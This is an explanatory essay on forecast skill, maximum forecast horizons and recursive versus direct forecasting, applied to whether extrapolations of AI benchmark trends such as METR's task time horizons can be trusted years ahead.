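# Forecast skill, forecast horizon and the extrapolation of AI benchmark trends

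## The question and the terms it needs

Trend extrapolation means forecasting by fitting a line or curve to past measurements and extending it. Researchers use it to estimate what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do several years from now, usually by extending results on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare systems. Statisticians have studied forecasts of changing quantities for decades, and they usually find that errors grow as forecasts look further ahead. The practical question is therefore how far ahead anyone can usefully extend an AI trend.

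### The extrapolation in dispute

The best-known extrapolation of an AI benchmark trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ranked AI systems by the length of software task they could complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending the trend, they estimated that AI would be able to complete a one-month task (167 working hours) in mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Their introduction gives a wider range, ending in mid-2031. Writing for METR in January 2026, Thomas Kwa gave the date as 2030 and said that it and the slope of the trend were among the paper's most important numbers.

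They chose a month partly because new employees take roughly that long to learn a job and start producing value, so an AI system that could work for a month might pick up background knowledge as a person does. Their 80% interval covers noise in the data and choices of method. It leaves out any future change in the trend and any gap between test tasks and real work, which they think account for most of the uncertainty.

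Some critics of METR's trend line object to what it measures. Marcus and Davis (2025) argue in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the vertical axis makes so little sense that nobody can predict anything from it. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR took its human times from a small group of engineers, recruited largely through its own staff's contacts and paid by the hour. Others object to the curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the same data and found that growth had already passed its steepest point, on 6 June 2025. They offered this as evidence that exponential forecasts are fragile and made no rigorous forecast of their own. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four shapes of curve and found that they matched past data about equally well. With three of them,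 the average dates for reaching one-month tasks were November 2027, January 2028 and September 2028. The fourth levels off and almost never reaches them.

### Benchmarks and the task time horizon

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a method for marking them. Researchers run an AI system on the tasks, and its score is usually the share it gets right. A single benchmark is a poor measure of long-run progress because it covers a narrow range of difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on it, though GPT-2 is much more capable. A test on which every new system gets full marks also fails to show which of them is more capable.

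METR mixed tasks of very different lengths and measured length by human working time. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person about three seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The researchers collected more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals and set each task's length to the geometric mean of the successful times. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable human times. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and an automatic scorer marked every attempt.

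The next step turns these successes and failures into a single number. For each AI system the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the probability *p* that the system succeeds on a task of human length *t*:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The number β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The number *h* is the system's **task time horizon**, the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%, because the bracket is zero when *t* equals *h* and σ(0) is one half.

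On this curve, a hypothetical system with an *h* of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 for each doubling of task length has a 65% chance of success on a 30-minute task, 35% on a two-hour task and 14% on an eight-hour one. It reaches 80% success at about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% length. This ratio is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% lengths of real systems were four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths.

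A two-hour task time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. It does not mean that the system works unaided for two hours, because AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The system's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new results, gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a task time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

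Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading system's task time horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The fitted horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the individual horizon estimates do not use release dates, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

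The **forecast horizon**, written τ, is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, and is different from the task time horizon. METR's claim concerns AI systems with a task time horizon of 167 hours, and it has a forecast horizon of a little over four years, from spring 2025 to mid-2029. A prediction about next month's AI systems has a short forecast horizon even if those systems can do year-long projects.

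### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI found another way around the narrowness of single benchmarks, which was to join many of them together. Its Epoch Capabilities Index rests on the method of Ho and colleagues, who assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows the same kind of S-curve:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that share no test can still be placed on one scale if a third model links their tests. Suppose one model has a score only on an easy test, another only on a hard test, and a third on both. The third model's two scores show how much the tests differ in difficulty, which puts the first two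 models on the same scale. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. By Epoch AI's count, the index now uses 41 benchmarks.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between models' scores are meaningful, so a score of 150 does not mean "15% better" than 130. METR's measure is in hours and minutes, which are easy to picture, but it requires a human completion time for every task.

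This fit doesn't use dates either, yet the best models' estimated capability rose in a nearly straight line over time. Ho and colleagues extended that line three years, to October 2028, and converted the result into a task time horizon. They got 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, and called the exercise naive.

### Why the graphs use a logarithmic scale

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios rather than equal amounts, as on an ordinary axis, so the step from one minute to two minutes is as tall as the step from one hour to two hours. This suits the METR data because the values cover a wide range. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a task time horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, an OpenAI model released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The rise is 3,300-fold, so on an ordinary axis the first few years would lie flat along the bottom.

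The logarithmic scale also turns steady doubling into a straight line. With logarithms to base 2, one unit is one doubling, and the trend becomes

$$\log_2 h(\tau) = \log_2 h(0) + g\,\tau$$

where *g* is the number of doublings a year. A doubling every 207 days makes *g* about 1.76. The METR date follows almost directly. From 110 minutes to 167 hours is 6.5 doublings, which take 3.7 years at that pace. Counting from o3's release, they end in late 2028. The published central estimate is some months later because o3 stood above the fitted line, and the extrapolation follows the line.

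Errors can also be measured in doublings. If METR had mismeasured every task time horizon by a factor of ten, the error would be 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months of progress at seven months each. This is why METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the public announcement of the work, says that a tenfold error would move the arrival dates by only around two years.

The Epoch index needs no such conversion because it already behaves like a logarithm of the task time horizon. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of that horizon. The index's gentle straight line and METR's steep upward curve, often shown side by side, are therefore "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis" (Lewis 2026, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*).

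The choice of scale also affects which curve seems to fit best. Ge and colleagues chose their S-curve to minimise squared errors in the task time horizon itself, whereas METR fitted the logarithm. On the raw scale, a miss of 20 minutes counts the same for any system, but early systems have horizons of seconds or a few minutes and can hardly contribute a miss that large, so the last few systems dominate the result. The average squared errors that Ge and colleagues report, 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, therefore mostly reflect how closely each curve passes the newest points. Ge and colleagues grant that the comparison is not rigorous and that continued exponential growth is plausible. METR avoids an S-curve because it has seen no slowing, and because the left half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

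### Stationary and non-stationary series

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity over time. It is **stationary** if its average, spread and dynamics (how each value depends on earlier ones) stay the same throughout. The length of a commuter's morning train ride is close to stationary if the timetable doesn't change. It varies from day to day, but last year's rides are a good guide to next year's. A series is **non-stationary** if its average, spread or dynamics change. A child's height is non-stationary because its average rises from year to year, and the growth speeds up in adolescence and then stops.

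By this definition the AI series are non-stationary. Task time horizons rose from seconds to hours, and taking logarithms makes the upward trend straighter but does not remove it. The growth rate also changed, according to the essay *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026), which estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since, so AI systems are now ahead of the trend line METR drew in 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also reports faster growth on three measures, most of them in programming and mathematics.

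### The sceptical argument

The argument from time-series statistics needs one more term. **Forecast skill** is how much smaller a forecast's squared error is than that of a stated simple reference forecast. A common reference is the *no-change forecast*, which assumes that the future value will equal today's. A forecast with no skill does no better than its reference. The argument then runs:

1. Errors compound in multi-step forecasts. If a forecaster predicts next year, then uses that prediction to predict the year after, each mistake feeds into the next step.
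2. Benchmark series are non-stationary.
3. In non-stationary series, forecasts lose their skill at long range.
4. So extrapolating AI trends several years ahead has no skill.

This conclusion goes well beyond the caution of Kwa and colleagues, who accept that the true error in their dates is larger than their interval shows. If the reference is the no-change forecast, step 4 means that their extrapolation for 2029 should be no more accurate than a guess that AI systems will still be limited to 110-minute tasks.

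The four steps are a reconstruction, and none of the critics above argues in this form. A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, comes close. The commenter distrusts extending a time series "without considering the variables that have driven that performance increase", and adds that the sources of recent progress seemed to be levelling off. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, raise a related worry in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They note that the field lacks resolved forecasts (those with known outcomes) against which to calibrate its methods.

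## Forecast skill and how far ahead it lasts

The choice of reference forecast can decide whether skill falls or rises as the forecast horizon grows, even in a very simple stationary series. Sceptics argue that forecasts of non-stationary series lose their skill at long range, but they do not specify a reference forecast. Most of the evidence on how far ahead forecasts work comes from series that economists have made roughly stationary.

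### The skill score

The usual score compares mean squared errors (MSE), the averages of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{skill}(\tau) = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{forecast}}(\tau)}{\text{MSE}_{\text{reference}}(\tau)}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, one as accurate as its reference scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. If a forecaster's temperature predictions typically miss by 2 degrees and the reference typically misses by 4, the squared errors are 4 and 16, and the skill is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75.

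Meteorologists rely on such scores because accuracy alone can mislead. Someone in a desert who predicts a dry day every day will nearly always be right, but has no skill relative to the local average. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, lists three common references: random chance, persistence and climatology. Persistence is a forecast of no change, and climatology is the long-run average for the place and season. Careful reports state which reference they use. ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, for instance, reports growing skill "above persistence" for its forecasts several weeks ahead.

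### A series that returns to its average

Imagine a river whose level varies around a normal height. After heavy rain it stands high, and each day it keeps a fixed fraction φ of the excess while new rain or dry weather adds a random shock. If *y* is the height above normal, then

$$y(t+1) = \varphi\,y(t) + \text{shock}, \qquad 0 < \varphi < 1$$

The shocks are independent, average zero and always have the same spread, so the series is stationary. Since nobody can foresee the shocks, the best forecast for τ days ahead is φ^τ·*y*(t). If φ = 0.9 and the river is 100 cm above normal today, the forecast is 90 cm above normal tomorrow, 59 cm in five days and 35 cm in ten.

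Let *V* be the variance of the river's height around normal. Someone who always forecasts the normal height has a mean squared error of *V* at any distance. The best forecast captures the part of the future height that today's height determines, and the variance of that part is φ^(2τ)·*V*. The error that remains is (1 − φ^(2τ))·*V*, which gives

$$\text{skill against the average} = \varphi^{2\tau}$$

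The no-change forecast misses by *y*(t+τ) − *y*(t). Each of the two heights has variance *V* and their covariance is φ^τ·*V*, so the mean squared error is 2(1 − φ^τ)·*V*. Dividing one error by the other and simplifying gives

$$\text{skill against the no-change forecast} = 1 - \frac{1-\varphi^{2\tau}}{2(1-\varphi^{\tau})} = \frac{1-\varphi^{\tau}}{2}$$

With φ = 0.9, and errors in multiples of *V*:

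| Days ahead | Error of the best forecast | Error of the no-change forecast | Skill against the average | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 1.30 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Both skill columns describe the same forecast. Its skill against the average shrinks by a constant factor each day, while its skill against the no-change forecast rises towards one half. The river's height usually changes little from one day to the next, so the no-change forecast is hard to beat one day ahead. When the river is in flood, the best forecast for ten days ahead is most of the way back to the normal height, while the no-change forecast still predicts a flood. From the seventh day on, the no-change forecast does worse than predicting the normal height.

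How skill changes with distance depends on the reference forecast. Meteorologists usually use climatology or persistence, but Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, also considers a blend of the two. The best river forecast is itself such a blend, with a weight of φ^τ on today's height and the rest on the normal height. Ten days ahead, the weights are 35% and 65%. Measured against a blend with the same weights, the best forecast has zero skill at every distance, so the claim that skill decays with distance is incomplete without a named reference.

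### The maximum forecast horizon

Measured against the average, the river forecast loses half its skill about every 3.3 days but never quite reaches zero. Other series have a sharp limit. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, give the example of a quantity that depends only on last period's value of another variable. Knowing that variable today helps predict the quantity next period, but not the period after. The paper defines the **maximum forecast horizon** as the furthest ahead that a forecast's expected squared error is still smaller than the variance of the series. Beyond that horizon, a forecast is no more accurate than the average.

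Series without a sharp limit still have a practical one, because a skill of 0.01 is of little use. In *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, Galbraith and Tkacz (2007) define the content horizon as the distance at which skill against the average drops below 10%, 5% or 2%. For the river, those distances are 10, 14 and 18 days.

Forecasters also have to estimate φ from past data, and their mistakes add to the forecast error. Breitung and Knüppel simulated this with φ = 0.42, the value they fitted to quarterly growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) from 1996 to 2016. A forecaster who knew the true value would have a skill of 0.18 one quarter ahead and 0.03 two quarters ahead. The simulated forecasters began with 100 quarters of data to estimate φ from. Their squared error was 12% below the variance one quarter ahead and 3% above it two quarters ahead, because by then the error from estimating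 φ outweighed the remaining skill.

*On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026) generalizes the limit to forecasts that state probabilities. Such a forecast can improve on a baseline that ignores current data by at most the mutual information between the future value and the forecaster's data, which is the amount by which the data reduce uncertainty about the future value. A better model can bring a forecaster closer to this limit, but only more informative data can raise it.

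Catt adds that the limit need not shrink smoothly as forecasts reach further ahead. A seasonal series might be predictable one to seven months ahead and again at eleven to thirteen months, but barely predictable in between. This can happen when a forecaster uses only part of the history, such as the latest figure. It cannot happen with the full history of a stationary series, because a forecaster looking eight months ahead could ignore the last three months of data and make the eleven-month forecast instead.

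### How far ahead economic forecasts work

Breitung and Knüppel tested real forecasts from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters every quarter. They used the average forecast for each of the G7 countries and the euro area, up to six quarters ahead, from 1996 to 2016, which gave at most 79 quarters per series. One test compared the squared errors with the variance of the outcomes, and the other checked whether forecasts and outcomes were positively correlated. They ran each test on forecasts one quarter further ahead at a time until a forecast failed.

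Forecasts of quarterly GDP growth stopped being informative after a median of 1.5 quarters on the squared-error test and 2 quarters on the correlation test. For changes in short-term interest rates, the median was 2 quarters on both. Inflation forecasts stayed informative for 3 quarters, but that figure overstates the forecasters' skill. They were predicting inflation over a whole year, so a forecast for three quarters ahead included the current quarter, for which they already had some data. Further ahead, they mostly predicted values close to the average. Forecasts of US inflation made in 2016 settled at about 2.3%, close to the 2.27% average over the whole period.

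Better data can extend how far ahead forecasts are informative. Breitung and Knüppel had left out periods when Japan's value-added tax changed sharply. When they included those periods, Japanese inflation forecasts were informative at least six quarters ahead, because the government announces such tax changes well in advance.

The tests can also underestimate how far ahead skill lasts. In the simulations with φ = 0.42, skill never falls to exactly zero, yet the tests most often put the limit at one quarter. That error matters little in practice, because the true skill four quarters ahead is about 0.001. It would matter more for a series with weak but lasting predictability, where Breitung and Knüppel warn that their method may underestimate the limit.

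Galbraith and Tkacz used statistical models instead of a survey. Their data covered 1969 to 2004 and included more than 200 quarterly series for each of the United States and Canada. They made hindcasts over the second half of the period with simple autoregressions (models that predict a series from its own past values), with models that drew on all the series at once, and with averages of the two. Their results varied widely between quantities. With a 5% threshold, the limit was one quarter for US GDP growth and one month for growth in industrial production. The US trade balance was still predictable at 16 quarters, the furthest they looked.

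They then compared these limits with about eighty published forecasting studies. Half of the studies of US GDP forecast at least eight quarters ahead, and the longest forecast forty. This suggests that economists were publishing forecasts that were no more informative than the average, though it doesn't prove that the studies were wrong, since a long-range forecast may stay close to the average.

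Galbraith and Tkacz found that US inflation was predictable for at least 36 months, compared with 3 quarters in the survey forecasts. The choice of period probably explains much of the gap. Their data include the high inflation of the 1970s and the fall that followed, so the whole-period average was a poor guide to any one decade. A model could easily beat it by staying near recent values. Galbraith and Tkacz acknowledge that a shift in the average would make them overestimate how far ahead inflation can be predicted. From 1996 to 2016 inflation stayed close to one level, which made the average much harder to beat.

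### Weather

Weather forecasts also fade towards the long-run average, but in large part because small errors in the starting conditions grow. For the river, even a perfect measurement today would not extend the forecast, because the shocks have not happened yet. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days in an early global model. Better measurements help less and less. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, show that in physics-based models the smallest starting errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, which is known as the butterfly effect. They also trained an AI weather model that was skilful for about nine days.

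Vonich and Hakim used hindcasts for 2020 to test how far ahead weather can be predicted. They took GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google, and worked backwards from the weather that followed to find the starting conditions that would have predicted it best. Errors ten days ahead fell by 86%, and some skill lasted 33 days. The method requires knowing the outcome, so nobody can yet use it to forecast. Part of the gain came from correcting GraphCast's faults. The same starting conditions improved a different AI model's forecasts by at most 21%.

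In an AI trend line, a mistake about today's level need not grow as the forecast extends further ahead. If METR had overstated every task time horizon by the same factor, its forecasts would be too high by that factor both next year and in 2029.

### Series that do not return to an average

All these limits assume that a series has a long-run average to return to. If the series is stationary, Catt's limit depends only on how far ahead the forecast is. Otherwise it also depends on the date, and an estimate from one period may not hold in the next.

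A growing series has no such average, and using one as the reference gives misleading skill scores. The middle of METR's trend line on the logarithmic scale is a task time horizon of about two minutes, and a reference forecast that AI systems will go back to two-minute tasks is very easy to beat. Breitung and Knüppel point out that for this type of non-stationary series, measured skill against the average approaches 1 as the data accumulate, even if the forecasts contain no useful information.

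Economists have two ways around the problem. Diebold and Kilian's *Measuring Predictability* replaces the average with a forecast for a much more distant date. Its measure is one minus the ratio of the expected error of a forecast *j* steps ahead to that of a forecast *k* steps ahead, where *k* is larger. The measure works for a random walk, a series in which every shock is permanent. If the random walk has no average drift, the expected squared error of a forecast grows in proportion to how far ahead it looks, so the measure equals 1 − *j*/*k*. With *k* at 40 quarters, it is 0.9 one year ahead and 0.5 five years ahead. These forecasts have zero skill against the no-change forecast at every distance, because the no-change forecast is the best one for such a series.

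Diebold and Kilian applied the measure to US investment from 1947 to 1994, again with *k* at 40 quarters. Predictability of private investment was close to 80% one quarter ahead, 20% a year ahead and about zero beyond two years. Spending on structures was still above 20% after five years, though the margins of error were wide. They fitted a straight trend line to the logarithms of nearly all the series and included it in both the near and the distant forecasts. The near-zero figure therefore applies to the ups and downs around the trend, and the best forecast of private investment more than two years ahead is the trend line.

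The other method is to forecast changes instead of levels. Breitung and Knüppel did this for interest rates, and their GDP series were already growth rates. The reference is then the average growth rate, so the two-quarter limit for GDP means that professional forecasters could not tell whether growth more than two quarters ahead would be above or below average. They could still estimate the future size of the economy from average growth, which is about 0.57% a quarter in the process that Breitung and Knüppel fitted to US data, or roughly 9% over four years. Galbraith and Tkacz likewise say that beyond the limit, the best remaining guide to the level of a growing series is the sum of its average growth rates.

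METR's extrapolation is also a sum of average growth rates. The economic studies use such a sum as the reference forecast, and more elaborate forecasts fail to beat it after a few quarters. These results are a good reason to doubt a prediction that AI progress will be unusually fast or slow in a particular quarter two years from now. But they don't justify replacing the trend line with the no-change forecast, because that choice depends on how large the average growth is compared with the noise and on whether the growth rate lasts.

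## Feeding a forecast back into the model

The sceptical argument starts from the claim that errors compound from step to step. Some forecasting models do use their own predictions as input for later steps. The harm this does depends on whether the model shrinks an error at each step, leaves it unchanged or enlarges it.

### Recursive and direct forecasts

The river from the previous section keeps 90% of its excess height each day, apart from new shocks. A **recursive forecast** needs only this one-day model, applied repeatedly, with each forecast treated as a measurement in the next step. If the excess is 100 cm today, the forecast is 90 cm for tomorrow, 81 cm for the second day and 73 cm for the third. A **direct forecast** uses a model fitted to the whole interval. In past pairs of measurements three days apart, the later excess averages about 73% of the earlier one, which gives 73 cm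 in a single step. A direct forecast for ten days ahead needs another model, fitted to pairs ten days apart.

Most models use several past values. A one-step model that uses the latest three makes its first forecast from three measurements and its second from two measurements and one forecast. From the fourth step on, it uses only its own forecasts. Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011), in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting*, warn that errors in the early forecasts then spread to the later ones. Direct forecasts avoid this, but they need a separate model for every distance. Because those models are fitted independently, their forecasts can form a jagged line where the best forecast is a smooth trend.

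### Bias and variance

A recursive forecast can be badly wrong if the one-step model leaves out a relevant input. Suppose a clinic's bookings depend only on bookings two days earlier, and 80% of any excess over the average carries over. A model that predicts each day from the day before shows no relationship, so its recursive forecast is the average for every future day. A direct model for two days ahead recovers the 80%. Statisticians call the recursive forecast's systematic error bias. A one-step model that also uses bookings from two days earlier can remove it.

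Direct forecasts have higher variance, meaning that their estimates would change more with a different sample of data. After ten days, 0.9¹⁰ of the river's excess remains, or 0.35. With 400 days of records, the standard large-sample formulas give a typical error of about 0.08 for the recursive estimate of this fraction and 0.12 for the direct one. The recursive forecaster uses all the data to estimate one daily factor, while the direct forecaster uses ten-day pairs. Two pairs that start a day apart share nine days of shocks, so each new pair adds little information.

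Theory alone can't show which problem is worse in practice. Many theorists preferred direct forecasts because they doubted that simple one-step models are ever complete. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested this on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002, including output, employment, interest rates and prices. For most series they made hindcasts from 1979 onwards, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, and re-estimated the models each month from the data available by then. They made direct and iterated forecasts from a series' own past and from pairs of series. The models used 4 or 12 months of past values, or a number chosen by a statistical criterion.

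Recursive forecasts usually had modestly smaller squared errors than direct forecasts, and their advantage grew with the forecast horizon. A 24-month recursive forecast feeds its own output back 23 times, so if compounding were the main problem at long range, direct forecasts should have gained ground as the horizon lengthened. The exceptions were wages, prices and money, for which direct forecasts beat recursive ones that used few past values, but not those that used many. As with the clinic, including more past values in the one-step model removed the bias.

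Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann reached a similar conclusion from theory and simulations in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*. Recursive forecasts do better in small samples and at long forecast horizons, where errors in estimating the model matter most, but direct forecasts can do better when the model has the wrong dynamics. AI benchmark series are short, so the small-sample result is more relevant to them.

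Ben Taieb and colleagues compared the methods on data from a forecasting competition called NN5. The data were 111 series of daily withdrawals from British cash machines, each about two years long, and the task was to forecast the next 56 days. Every method used the same learning algorithm, which finds past stretches that resemble the latest one and averages what followed them. In the set-up that did best in preliminary tests, the average percentage error was 19.1% for recursive forecasts, 20.1% for direct ones and 18.8% for a single model that produced all 56 days at once. On the competition's own test period, the three figures were 21.4%, 21.5% and 20.3%.

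Recursive forecasts beat direct ones in nearly all of the twelve set-ups, but other choices mattered more. Removing the weekly and monthly patterns from the data before forecasting cut the error of the recursive forecasts from 22.2% to 19.1%. The worst method was a hybrid that fitted a new model for each day and also fed in all the earlier forecasts. Its error was about 40% or more when the researchers left the weekly and monthly patterns in.

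### Where the errors come from

In *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, Green, Day and colleagues (2025) divide the expected squared error into unpredictable noise, bias from the limits of the chosen type of model, and variance from fitting it to limited data. They challenge the common view that recursive forecasts always have more bias and less variance than direct forecasts.

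Their simplest case is a linear rule that predicts tomorrow as *b*₁ times today's value plus *b*₂ times yesterday's. Applying it twice gives a two-day rule with weights *b*₁² + *b*₂ on today and *b*₁*b*₂ on yesterday. Green and colleagues prove that some choice of *b*₁ and *b*₂ reproduces any pair of weights that a direct two-day model could use, so recursion adds no bias. This applies to the best coefficients a one-step rule could have. A forecaster who fits the rule to one-day errors may not find them, so recursive forecasts can still be biased in practice. In the clinic example, a daily factor of 0.894 would give a perfect two-day forecast, since 0.894² is 0.8, but fitting the factor to one-day changes gives zero.

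Recursion can even reduce bias when the rule is non-linear. Applying a simple rule twice creates terms that a direct model of the same type lacks, and these terms sometimes bring the forecast closer to the truth. Green and colleagues tested this on ETTm1, a standard set of readings from electricity transformers, with very small neural networks that forecast two steps ahead. Over 50 runs of each experiment, the recursive networks had lower average error, but their results varied more from run to run. The test covered only two steps, so it gives little evidence about long-range forecasts.

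In simulations with linear rules, recursive forecasts did better than direct ones when most of the noise was real change in the quantity, and worse when most of it was measurement error. Benchmark results contain a good deal of measurement error, which is a reason not to forecast them by repeatedly applying a rule to the latest score.

### When a wrong factor compounds

The effect of a wrong daily factor is easy to calculate. Suppose that the true factor is φ, the forecaster's estimate is φ + δ, and today's excess is *y*. The ideal forecast for τ steps ahead is φ^τ·*y* and the actual one is (φ + δ)^τ·*y*, so the mistake in φ adds an error of

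$$\big[(\varphi+\delta)^{\tau} - \varphi^{\tau}\big]\,y$$

With an error of δ = 0.05 and *y* = 1, this comes to:

| Steps ahead | φ = 0.9 | φ = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 0.11 | 12.8 |

The forecast error grows without limit only if φ, or the forecaster's estimate of it, is above one, as it does with φ = 1.02. With φ = 0.9, the error peaks at 0.26 after 13 steps and then shrinks, because forecasts made with the true and estimated factors both fall back to the average. If the estimate is exactly one and φ is lower, the error levels off at the size of *y*.

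Moreira (2026), in *The Granularity Paradox*, uses the same formula to argue that finer time steps ruin long-range forecasts. A forecast for a year ahead takes 12 monthly steps or 365 daily ones, and Moreira says that over 365 steps even a small error in φ leads to "exponential divergence". But a daily factor is closer to one than a monthly factor, and a forecaster can estimate it much more precisely. With 13 years of data on a series whose monthly factor is 0.9, equivalent to a daily factor of 0.9965, the typical estimation error is about 0.035 for the monthly factor and 0.0012 for the daily one. Carried forward a year, these give errors of 0.13*y* and 0.12*y*, so the finer steps make almost no difference if the daily model has the right form.

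Moreira's own data do not show general exponential divergence either. They cover Portuguese government contracts for IT services from 2012 to 2024. Moreira forecast spending for the year ahead with ten models and six step sizes, from annual to daily, and measured the percentage error in the total. An LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from step to step, had an error of 19.7% with monthly steps, 35.9% with two-weekly steps and 4.4% with daily steps. The error of ARIMAX, a statistical model that uses its own past values, rose from 20.7% with monthly steps to 32.5% with weekly steps. It was almost the same with daily steps, at 32.6%, although the daily forecast took seven times as many steps as the weekly one.

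One model, Holt-Winters, did break down. It keeps running estimates of level, trend and season, and its error rose from 19% with monthly steps to 426% with daily ones. Recursion can fail badly, but this depends on the model. The study covers only one series, and each neural network result comes from a single run. A straight line fitted to time was the steadiest method, with errors between 16.1% and 17.0% at all six step sizes. Moreira attributes this to the line having no feedback loop.

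*Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (Huang, 2026), which studies weekly counts of infectious diseases in Japan, gives a bound on the gap between a model's probabilities and the true ones when a forecaster simulates the model forward. If the model has the right form, the bound grows with the square root of the number of steps, so forecasting four times as far ahead only doubles it. A small gap in probabilities can still mean a large error in the quantity itself if the series multiplies, so the result doesn't remove the danger of a factor above one.

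### A trend line adds instead of multiplying

METR's trend line adds *b* doublings a year. It can be applied recursively, by adding *b* to today's level and then *b* to each result. After τ years this adds τ·*b* doublings, the same as one direct step of τ years. An error of δ in the slope becomes an error of τ·δ in the forecast, so it grows linearly with τ.

METR's interval for the doubling time corresponds to between 1.52 and 2.20 doublings a year. After one year, the fast end is 0.4 doublings above the central forecast and the slow end is 0.2 below it. After four years, the gaps are 1.7 and 1.0 doublings. Getting from o3 to one-month tasks requires 6.5 doublings, which would take 3.0 years at the fast end and 4.3 years at the slow end.

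When the time horizon is measured in hours instead of doublings, the same rule multiplies it by about 3.4 each year. Because that factor is well above one, the error in hours compounds, and after four years the fast end of the interval is 3.3 times the central forecast. It is fair to call METR's forecast of a task time horizon in hours very uncertain. But the forecast people care about is usually a date, and its error depends on the slope in doublings.

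Forecast errors come from new shocks each year as well as from the slope. The next section covers how these shocks add up. The forecast also assumes that the slope is constant, which is wrong if the pace of progress depends on how much progress has already been made.

### When AI speeds up AI research

AI companies use their own systems to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas. If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI, then AI capability in one year affects how much it grows in the next. A forecast that includes this loop is fully recursive, because the forecaster has to estimate next year's capability before estimating how fast it will grow the year after.

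A simple version starts with growth of 3 doublings a year, a little below the tenfold a year that one recent essay estimated for task time horizons. Each year the growth rate is 1 + *r* times what it was the year before. After *n* years the total is

$$3\,\big[1 + (1+r) + \dots + (1+r)^{n-1}\big] = 3\cdot\frac{(1+r)^n - 1}{r}$$

with 3*n* as the total when *r* is zero.

| Yearly change in growth rate (*r*) | Doublings after three years | Doublings after five years |
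|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 0 | 9 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 10.9 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 14.3 | 40 |

Help from AI raises *r*, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it. If *r* is −0.2, growth slows so much that the total never passes 15 doublings. All four cases are identical in the first year, but by the fifth year the highest and lowest differ by 30 doublings, a factor of about a billion.

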